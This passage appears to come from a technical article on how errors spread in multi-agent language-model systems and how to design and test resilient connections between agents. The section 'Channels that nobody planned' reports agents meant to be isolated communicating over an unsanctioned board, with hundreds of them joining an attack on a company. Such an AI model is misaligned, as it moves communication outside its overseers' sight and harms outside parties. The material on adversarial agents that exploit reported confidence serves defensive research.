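How agents use each other's answers may matter more than the number of links. With ten agents and ten links, a method that designed the network but left the agents' instructions unchanged scored 0.490 on the mathematics problems. A random network with improved instructions scored 0.785, close to the 0.813 that *ResMAS* achieved by designing both the network and the instructions. *ResMAS* instructs agents to look for valid points in others' answers and be wary of misleading ones. In R_err, such instructions lower q rather than k.

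### How the system combines answers

Three agents that report to a fourth form the same topology whether they answer the same question or different ones. Suppose each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. If all three answer the same question and the fourth takes a majority vote, as with the spacecraft computers, the result is wrong 0.7% of the time. If each answers a different part of a question and the fourth joins the answers, they form a series system, and the result is wrong 14% of the time. In general, joining n parts without checks can multiply the probability of failure by at most n (*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, 2026).

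This distinction helps explain why a hierarchy did best in the experiments of Huang et al. They put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems. In some runs, they rewrote the agent's instructions so it made subtle mistakes, and in others they inserted errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, by 10.5% in flat groups, whose members all exchange messages with each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchies. The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

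In MAD, one of the hierarchies, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them. If one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. In MetaGPT, one of the chains, the faulty agent writes the program and the final agent tests it, but no other agent writes a second version. Huang et al. attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. A hierarchy with only one source of evidence lacks this advantage, which is consistent with its poor result when messages were lost.

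The types of task may explain part of the gap. Both the chains and the flat groups included a system that only writes code, and a faulty agent did the most damage in code, with an average drop of 22.6%. The hierarchies handled all four types of task, including translation, where the drop was 4.7%. Inserted errors occasionally improved the results, by up to 12.1% when MAD used GPT-3.5 to judge the quality of texts.

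Huang et al. also tested two remedies in the two most vulnerable systems. They told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector to review and correct messages. Together, the remedies recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance without removing any links.

### Compared with what?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents on six sets of tasks, from financial analysis to software repair. They compared single agents with four kinds of team and matched the total amount of text each could generate. In an independent team, agents work alone and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralized team, an orchestrator checks the agents' outputs, while in a decentralized team the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct exchange between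 agents.

The paper gives an error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. They aren't ratios of failure rates, since the single agents failed 53% of the time and no team could fail even twice as often. The last column of the table below shows those ratios, calculated from the overall success rates.

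| System | Error amplification | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Independent teams did worst by either measure, but the difference in failure rates is modest. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification did not by itself significantly predict performance. The independent teams' results are not evidence that errors spread without links, because no agent saw another's answer. Each agent's mistakes went straight into the final output. A majority vote, as in *ResMAS*, would have discarded some of them.

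Results varied widely between tasks, which the overall averages don't show. In financial analysis, where agents can examine different sources separately, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning task where each step depends on the one before, the same kind of team lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent teams lowered it to 17.0%. Extra agents generally didn't help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

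Kim and colleagues compared teams with a single agent and did not deliberately introduce faults. *ResMAS* scored each team against its own accuracy without faults, and Huang et al. also measured how far a system's performance fell below its normal level. These measures can rank the same systems differently. A team that always answered at random would lose no accuracy when its agents failed at random, so it would get a perfect resilience score of 1. A planning team could lose little performance when one agent was faulty and still do far worse than one agent working alone.

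### Errors that reach one agent or all of them

The effect of an error also depends on how many agents receive it at the start. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted false information into questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models in six workflows, including a chain, a debate, a hierarchy and a mesh. In some runs they gave the false information to one agent, and in others they put it in the input that all agents shared.

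On average across the six workflows, an error at one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. An error in the shared input is a common-cause failure, and comparing answers does little to expose it.

With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy in the mesh fell from 38% to 8% when the error was in the shared input. A workflow where agents revise their work after feedback started slightly lower, at 34%, but fell only to 28%. The largest model was the most accurate in every workflow when there were no errors, but a shared error still lowered its teams' accuracy by 21 to 33 points.

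Yu and colleagues also tested whether measurements of individual agents can predict how a whole team responds. They measured how much each agent's output changed when they changed its input, then combined these measurements along the links. The predictions ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and measured responses, compared with 0.47 for a direct comparison of the team's input and output. They were less accurate about the size of the response, with an average error of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the direct method. A developer could therefore use this approach to find the workflow most sensitive to errors, but not to estimate how much accuracy it would lose.

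### Unreliable neighbours

An agent that knew which neighbours were wrong could ignore them and still benefit from the rest. In distributed computing, a Byzantine component is one that may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different neighbours. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the term both to faulty agents, which follow the rules but make mistakes, and to adversarial agents, which don't follow the rules.

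In their method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own. It discards the lowest-scoring answers that fall below its own score, up to a limit of F, the largest number of unreliable neighbours any agent is expected to have. It then uses the remaining answers to revise its own. For comparison, the team tested an earlier method in which agents rely on the confidence their neighbours report. The adversarial agents always reported full confidence.

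The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after discussion in a complete network. On HMMT-25, three of the seven agents were adversarial. On the other tests, one was adversarial and two were weaker models.

| Test | Relying on reported confidence | Scoring neighbours' answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (100 problems) | 53% → 42% | 54% → 54% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | 69% → 14% | 70% → 70% |
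| AIME 2025 | 62% → 0% | 61% → 59% |
| HMMT-25 | 57% → 6% | 57% → 53% |

Both columns had the same number of links, so density can't explain the difference. The comparison puts the earlier method at a disadvantage, because the adversarial agents exploited the signal it relies on. The new method also prevented losses more than it produced gains. Across all the team's tests, discussion changed average accuracy by between −3.8 and +7.6 percentage points.

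An agent with three neighbours that discards three answers learns nothing from the discussion, so Lee and colleagues require a network to be (F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group must have a member with at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group. The complete network of seven agents meets this condition for F = 3.

Sparse links between modules would slow the spread of an error, but they also give agents too few outside messages to filter safely. In the six-node network of two triangles, no agent has more than one neighbour outside its own triangle, so the network fails the condition even for F = 1. Adding links from A to F and from B to E doesn't help, because each agent still has only one outside neighbour. If agents discard the few messages they get from the other module, the two modules can settle on different answers.

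The method also depends on how well agents judge answers. An overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its own mistake. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversarial behaviour, and only in teams of seven or nine agents. A team that withstands ordinary mistakes, or this one attack, may still be vulnerable to an attacker who chooses which agent to corrupt and adapts its messages to the filter.

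## Failures that modules share without a visible link

A common-cause failure can stop several modules that have no link between them. If a power cut stops two servers, disconnecting them from each other beforehand would not have kept either one running. In a cascade, damage spreads from one module to another, so a timely repair or a cut link can stop it from spreading further. The two kinds of failure can look alike afterwards, because an operator finds several broken modules in either case.

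### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to calculate how much a common cause matters. It divides a component's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. A share β of failures has a cause that disables every component in the group, and the rest strike each component independently. The probability that all n components fail together is then approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

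Suppose two units each fail 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail at once 0.25% of the time. If instead a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, that cause produces a joint failure 0.5% of the time. Their remaining failures coincide by chance another 0.2% of the time, so both fail about 0.7% of the time.

| Units, of which one is enough | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
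|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

Adding units makes it less likely that they all fail independently at once, but it doesn't prevent shared failures. The third unit helps a little, and the fourth adds almost no protection. Even if only 1% of failures are shared, three units fail together about five times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

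The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, points out in its risk handbook that the model leaves out failures of more than one component but not the whole group. The NRC's own models give separate shares to failures of exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. If half of a unit's shared failures involve only one of the other two units, all three fail 0.28% of the time rather than 0.51%. The NRC still considers the simpler model useful when data are scarce, as they usually are for AI systems.

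### Programs written by different people

Copies of one program share all its bugs. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having several programmers independently implement the same specification. All their versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

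Six of the versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a recalculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, but independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced less than one.

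The students made the same mistakes without communicating. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and using two universities didn't help, since the common faults appeared at both.

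Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They limited their claim to one application and short programs, and said that N-version programming might still work, though less well than it would if the versions failed independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used 23 language models in five agent systems, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, where about 115 were expected by chance.

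Changing the programming language made little difference. According to Shape of Code, at least 424 of the 429 inputs made two or more versions fail in each language (Pascal, Python and Rust). Nearly all of the inputs must therefore have done so in all three.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of versions. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio, a drop of about two-thirds, and 68% of trios never failed. But if the versions had failed independently at the same rates, voting would have removed more than 99.9% of the failures, and the average trio would have failed only about 0.3 times.

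The two teams used the same specification but disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weak points in the specification, while Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults came from it. If Ron and colleagues are right, the specification linked all the versions, and a diagram of the running system would not show that link.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

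Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked whether language models from different companies make errors independently. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other, Helm, with 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

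| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a low baseline for how often modules agree on a wrong answer, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But a plausible wrong option is itself a common cause of failure, and the errors it produces harm a vote as much as other shared errors do.

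Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate. On Helm, a shared company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. On HuggingFace, the increases were about 7 points for a shared company and 5 for accuracy. A possible reason for the accuracy effect is that strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a misleading wrong answer.

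*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found a similar pattern in a test of 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of six leading models had an average correlation of 0.44. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

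n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For six judges with an average correlation of 0.44, the result is about 1.9. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. The correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was only 0.07, so the errors of a mixed panel would be more independent, though the leading models were more accurate.

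*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. By the same formula, the three count as 1.2 independent forecasters. Forecasting errors exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper gives typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

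Shared errors also weaken checking. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the grading model's own mistakes. The problem is worse when an agent reviews the work of another agent built on the same model.

### Voting among copies of one model

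Developers often give several agents different roles but run them all on the same base model. The agents' answers vary because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and this variation can make the agents look independent.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses questions that require a rough numerical estimate to separate a model's typical error on each question from the scatter of its individual answers around that error. The scatter was almost independent from one answer to the next, so averaging many answers from one model removes it but leaves the typical error. The typical errors of different models also correlated, at about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, so changing models helps less than it would if those errors were independent.

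A small calculation shows how this affects a majority vote. Suppose a model answers 80% of two-choice questions correctly on average. In the first case, it has an 80% chance of being right on every question. In the second, it has a 95% chance on four-fifths of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, where something misleads it.

| Agents voting | Every question equally hard | One-fifth of questions misleading |
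|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94% | 81.1% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 80% |

In the second version, adding agents improves the vote very little at first and then makes it slightly worse. On a misleading question, a large vote is almost certain to produce the wrong answer, because that is the answer the model gives most often. The agents are also nearly unanimous, so a user who took their agreement as confirmation would be most confident where the team is wrong.

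Developers can't use the model's average accuracy to tell the two versions apart. The team of 32 agents in Niu and colleagues' calculation is an example of the first version. Rewording the agents' instructions might change some of the shared errors, but in the estimation study, differences between runs, including differences in prompts, accounted for at most 11% of the variation in errors.

### One service under many modules

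Modules can also share the infrastructure they run on. On the night of October 19, 2025, a fault in Northern Virginia disrupted Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and many of its customers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events.

The fault began in a part that AWS had built with redundancy. Three independent copies of a program, each in a separate zone, updated the list of network addresses that other systems use to find DynamoDB, a database service. All three wrote to the same record. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new list with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the record empty, and the automatic system could not repair it.

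| Pacific time | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB | Other systems could no longer find its address |
| 11:48 PM | Launches of new virtual servers | The system that manages the servers needs DynamoDB |
| 2:25 AM | Launches, still | DynamoDB was back, but the backlog overwhelmed the management system |
| 5:30 AM | Some load balancers, which spread traffic over servers | Health checks failed on new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived |
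| 7:04 AM | Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, for a second time | Failed health checks shut down servers that it needed |

Engineers restored the address record after about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. Virtual servers already running were unaffected.

Within AWS, this was a cascade involving dependency links and overload. For two customers' programs that both used DynamoDB, the same event was a common-cause failure. The classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary, and a developer's diagram usually leaves out the cloud provider.

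Being far from the failure didn't always protect customers either. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries with one kind of login in any region of the world, because the software looked up user groups in Virginia. AWS had also designed its support site to bypass a certain subsystem if it stopped responding. The subsystem returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate users. This kind of safeguard can miss any silent failure, in which a component keeps responding but gives wrong output.

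heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Evidence about AI services is thinner. A list in Converge Digest includes SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building and running machine learning models, but gives no details of how badly the outage affected it. The risk for AI systems is plain enough without them. A team of agents might use models from two companies as a precaution and lose both if the companies rent servers in the same region.

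### Channels that nobody planned

Some links are missing from the diagram because they formed after it was drawn. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

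Although this system's modules were supposed to have no links, information from one agent could reach hundreds of others, so nobody could treat the agents' runs as independent tests.

### Measuring hidden coupling

A diagram of intended links therefore understates how closely modules are coupled. The simplest way to find the remaining coupling is to run the modules on the same inputs and count how often they fail together, as Knight and Leveson did. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10. If both are wrong on 40, the beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.36, so more than a third of each agent's errors have a shared cause.

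Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that counting pairs isn't enough for larger groups. For example, two groups might each have three models, A, B and C, and face four equally common types of question.

| Type of question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A and B |
| 3 | C | A and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | B and C |

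In both groups of three models, each model is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, the same rate as if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions in the first group and on none in the second. Voting, or any other way of choosing among the models' answers, can't produce a right answer when all of them are wrong, so the first group's accuracy can't exceed 75%.

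The second group could in principle score 100%, but a majority vote would get only a quarter of the questions right if the models that got a question wrong all gave the same answer. A developer therefore needs to test the actual voting rule as well as count the questions that every model gets wrong.

Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice what a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Rare shared failures are hard to measure for the same reason, and a short test that finds none is weak evidence that models fail independently.

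Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a single joint error may also be due to chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) puts every question to each model five times and compares all 25 pairs of answers from two models. Its score covers only the pairs with at least one wrong answer, and is the share of those in which both models give the same wrong answer.

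These counts show that modules fail together, but not whether the reason is a common cause or an unseen link. To find out, a developer has to interfere with one module and watch the others. If stopping module A changes how module B behaves, and the two are supposedly unconnected, the diagram is missing a link. If B carries on as before, their joint failures more likely have a shared cause. The developer also has to make A send false output, because a hidden channel may do no harm until it carries some.

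## Designing and testing the connections

A developer who finds a risky link between two modules can keep it and add software at the boundary to limit what passes, how often and for how long. Most of these mechanisms come from web services, and each can cause a fault of its own.

| Mechanism | Fault it limits | Fault it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout: stop waiting after a set time | A caller waits for a reply that never comes | The caller abandons work that was nearly finished |
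| Limited retries: try again a few times | Brief, random failures | Extra load and repeated actions |
| Circuit breaker: stop calling a module after repeated errors | Callers waste requests on a broken module | A recovered module stays cut off |
| Bulkhead: give each link its own pool of resources | One slow module uses up everything | One pool runs short while another is idle |
| Message contract: reject messages that break agreed rules | Missing or malformed content | The receiver rejects usable messages |
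| Fallback: switch to a simpler or spare module | The loss of a supplier | The spare becomes overloaded, or quality drops unnoticed |
| Quarantine: isolate a suspect module | An error spreads to other modules | A false alarm stops healthy work |

### Timeouts and retries

A long timeout ties up the caller's memory and connections while it waits. A short one makes callers give up on requests that would have succeeded, and if they all try again, a slight slowdown can become an outage. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable share of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout to the response time that 99.9% of requests stay within. Choosing a timeout this way is presumably harder for language models, whose response time depends on how much they write.

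Retries multiply when several layers use them. Suppose service A calls B, B calls C, and C calls D, and each caller makes up to three attempts. If D is down, C calls it three times and reports a failure to B. B calls C twice more, with the same result, and reports a failure to A, which then calls B twice more. D receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls for one request, and with five layers of callers it would receive 243.

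If each call to D fails with probability f, independently of the others, D receives an average of (1 − f²⁷)/(1 − f) calls per request. If only C retries, the average is (1 − f³)/(1 − f).

| Chance that a call to D fails | Calls to D if A, B and C all retry | Calls to D if only C retries | Requests that succeed if all retry | Requests that succeed if only C retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | almost 100% | 99.9% |
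| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | almost 100% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.7 | 94% | 27% |
| 100% | 27 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The calculation in the third row, which seems to favour retrying at every layer, assumes that failures are due to chance. If D fails because it is overloaded, nine times as many calls will make it fail more often. Amazon therefore advises retrying at only one layer, both in the Builders' Library and in AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*.

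Agent systems can have layers of retries that their developers overlook. The standard Python library for calling OpenAI's models retries twice by default, as Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*. An agent may also call a tool again, and an orchestrator may reassign the whole task. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, agents called the same tool again after 21% of failures, switched to another tool after 57%, and finished without further tool calls after 22%.

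Retries work well for the faults they are meant for. In *AgentCheck*, retries raised the weakest agent's success under timeout errors from as little as 30% to 100%. When a tool returned out-of-date data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever protection the researchers used. Retries also can't fix a permanent error such as a missing file, and *ChromaFlow* (2026) warns that retrying in such cases uses up an agent's budget without giving it new evidence.

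A retry can also repeat an action, because a request that timed out may still have gone through. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiver recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether language models reuse the right key. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when a second, unsuitable key was described in the prompt as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when that key was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. Having ordinary software attach the key is probably safer than leaving the choice to the agent.

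### Overload that outlasts its cause

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) described a pattern in which a temporary problem overloads a system and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the problem has gone. They call this feedback loop the root cause of the failure, because many different triggers can start it (quoted in Brooker, 2021).

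*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. It may then answer too slowly to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, 21 of them from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of those 21 incidents. In over 55% of them, engineers reduced the load directly, for example by refusing requests. One incident lasted more than three days. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. These counts don't measure how common metastable failures are among all outages, because the team searched public reports for them and often had to classify incidents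 from incomplete descriptions.

Zhang and Wang reproduced such a failure in vLLM, a program that runs language models. Requests arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times.

The burst left about 182 seconds of unfinished work, so new requests timed out before the program reached them. Four attempts per request raised normal demand from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity, enough to sustain the overload. For all three models tested, clients received no answer to any request that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst. Without retries, service recovered within those 12 minutes. It also recovered with retries after a smaller burst that left 54 seconds of work.

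Cancelling work for clients who had given up never restored service on its own. Clients received answers to only 12% to 38% of the requests they made after the burst. Each retry joined the back of a queue about 120 seconds long, so it typically reached the front less than half a second before it timed out. In traces of one model, 79% to 85% of the prompt text that vLLM processed belonged to requests it later cancelled.

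Other remedies did restore service. One is a retry budget, which rejects retries once they exceed 10% of first attempts. Another is to attach each retry to the original request to wait for its answer, which creates no new work. The table gives results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from two sets of runs. "Later requests" are those that arrived at least two minutes after the burst.

| Remedy | Burst requests answered | Later requests answered within two minutes |
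|---|---|---|
| None | about 52% | 0% |
| Retry budget | about 53% | 78–82% |
| Retry budget and cancellation | about 52% | 99% |
| Attaching retries to the original request | 100%, nearly half of them late | 83–90%, the rest late |

A retry budget combined with cancelling abandoned requests suits users who need prompt answers, while attaching each retry to the original request suits agents that can't finish without a reply. Attaching and cancellation can interfere with each other. When vLLM cancelled abandoned requests immediately, retries had nothing to attach to and service didn't recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this. Developers therefore need to test mechanisms together as well as separately.

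These results come from one program on one type of processor, with artificial requests and a single retry policy. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes queueing models and simulations that predict when a service is vulnerable, without overloading a real one.

### Circuit breakers, bulkheads and fallbacks

A circuit breaker normally lets calls to a module through. After too many errors it blocks them for a while, then allows a few test calls to see whether the module has recovered. Amazon Builders' Library warns that the sudden switch between allowing and blocking calls is hard to test and can lengthen recovery. It prefers to allow unlimited retries until an allowance runs out, then restrict them to a fixed rate. A circuit breaker that counts errors also misses silent failures.

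A bulkhead keeps one slow module from blocking the others. Suppose a coordinator can have 20 requests open at once, and sends one a second to a search tool that normally answers in two seconds. If the tool starts taking a minute, requests to it fill all 20 places within about 20 seconds, and the coordinator can't reach any other module. Limiting the tool to ten places would leave ten for the other modules. The drawback, as with separate quotas for teams of agents, is that reserved places may go unused.

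*EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small language models, includes circuit breakers, bulkheads, retries and timeouts. The case for using circuit breakers and bulkheads in agent systems seems to rest on practice in web services rather than on measurements of agents.

A fallback can cause a new failure if many modules switch to it at once. In *ContinuityBench* (2026), 100 requests moved simultaneously from a failed model provider to a backup that accepted 15 requests a minute. The backup refused most of them, and they all retried every two seconds, making almost 3,000 attempts a minute. The proposed remedy is jitter, a random delay that spreads out the retries. But even if perfectly spaced, the 100 requests would take at least six minutes, so the backup also needs enough capacity.

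### Contracts and quarantine

A message contract specifies what a message must contain, such as a price, a date and a source. The evidence checks Zhou and colleagues tested on agent messages work similarly. However, a message can satisfy every format rule and still be false.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, compared giving a tax task to one agent with dividing it among two, three or five. Software checked each agent's record for required fields, a cited rule and internal consistency. All four arrangements handled timeouts and a tool outage well. A single invented record in the correct format lowered accuracy in every arrangement, with the largest drops in the more divided ones. The narrower agents may have had too little information to notice the error. This was a pilot with 40 artificial cases and one family of models, so the arrangements could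 rank differently with other cases or models.

A contract can do more if it checks messages against a reliable reference. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a language model directing work through a seven-stage pipeline reduced the spread of errors by a factor of about 5.5. But the model had access to a trusted value from before the error, and *OrchestraBench* attributes most of the improvement to that value rather than to the model's ability to detect errors.

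Quarantine must also cover agents that have already used the bad output. *Airlock*, by Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), is a system that records which agents use which data. After an alert, it finds all agents that used the suspect output, directly or through others, and blocks their pending actions while unaffected agents keep working. In 1,832 test runs, it blocked every faulty action attempted after the alert.

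This protection begins only with the alert, so it does not cover silent failures. Detectors can also raise false alarms. Suppose one message in 1,000 is faulty, and a detector catches 90% of faulty messages but also flags 1% of good ones. Among 1,000 messages, it raises about one correct alarm and ten false ones. If each alarm triggered a quarantine, more than nine in ten quarantines would interrupt work that had no fault.

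### A test procedure

For example, suppose a company uses two teams of two agents each. The research team checks whether a supplier's safety certificate is valid, and the purchasing team decides whether to place an order. A coordinator, which is ordinary software, passes messages between them. A developer could test the connections as follows:

1. **List the links and what each carries.** The coordinator carries findings to the purchasing team. The researchers share a document store, and all four agents share a model service.
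2. **Find the bridge nodes and shared causes.** The coordinator is a bridge node. A false document could mislead both researchers, and a slow model service would affect both teams.
3. **Inject one fault for each type of link.** The developer can stop the coordinator, withhold a finding that the buyer needs, slow down the model service, and replace a correct finding with a plausible false one. Faults injected one at a time are easier to interpret, but the developer should then also test likely combinations.
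4. **Record task success, spread beyond the module and silent failures.** A correct order can hide an error that reached the purchasing team, and a failed one may or may not have produced a warning.
5. **Compare the result with a less modular system at equal cost.** Here that could be a single agent that does both jobs with the same number of model calls.

For the third step, Zhou and colleagues sent undisturbed runs through the same test software as the faulty ones, so the software couldn't explain any difference between them. They also confirmed that each fault had reached its target, because a fault that never takes effect would make the system look robust.

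*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) offers a practical way to measure how false information spreads between agents. The researchers put it into only the first of four agents, so any trace of it in the others must have passed from one agent to another. They recorded how far it travelled, whether it reached the final output, and whether it affected all four agents.

Santos's results show why designs should be compared using equal resources. The one-agent design was 16 percentage points more accurate after an injected timeout than without a timeout, presumably because the restart gave the agent a second attempt. A system with more attempts can therefore look more robust for reasons unrelated to modularity. When Santos matched the amount of text, a single agent without an orchestrator scored 6.5 points below the two-agent design, a difference that could be due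 to chance.

Testing for rare failures takes many runs. If 300 runs produce no silent failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Three designs for the two teams

The developer of the purchasing system could connect the teams in three ways:

- **One handoff.** One researcher checks the certificate and sends the finding to the buyer through the coordinator.
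- **Two independent paths.** The second researcher checks a different source, without seeing the first finding, and sends the result directly to the buyer.
- **Full exchange.** All four agents read each other's answers and then answer again. Both researchers' findings reach the buyer directly and through the coordinator, which makes four routes.

If the two findings differ, the buyer checks the certificate again and gets the right answer 90% of the time. If only one finding arrives, the buyer uses it. The following probabilities are invented, and each fault occurs alone:

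- During network trouble, each route loses its message 30% of the time, independently of the others.
- If the first researcher is wrong and the second sees the answer, the second adopts it a third of the time. This is the adoption rate q from the formula for R_err.
- During an overload, the model service completes between one and ten calls before the deadline, with each number equally likely. One handoff needs two calls, two paths need three, and full exchange needs eight.

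The table shows how often the buyer makes the right decision in time.

| Fault | One handoff | Two independent paths | Full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trouble | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| Coordinator stops | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| First researcher is wrong | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Model service is overloaded | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Both sources repeat the same false claim | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each design is best for at least one fault. Full exchange provides the most routes around lost messages. It does worse than two independent paths when one researcher is wrong, because the second researcher may adopt the error, and the buyer would then see no disagreement. Even if the second researcher corrected the first every time the error didn't spread, full exchange would reach only 67%. One handoff is best during an overload because it needs the fewest calls.

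The designs also differ in how often they fail silently. When the first researcher is wrong, the design with one handoff always fails without warning. Full exchange fails silently a third of the time, when both researchers agree on the wrong answer. With two independent paths, the buyer always sees a disagreement first and could ask a person for help.

The best choice overall depends on how often each fault occurs. Suppose that in 1,000 orders, one fault occurs 50 times and the other two occur twice each.

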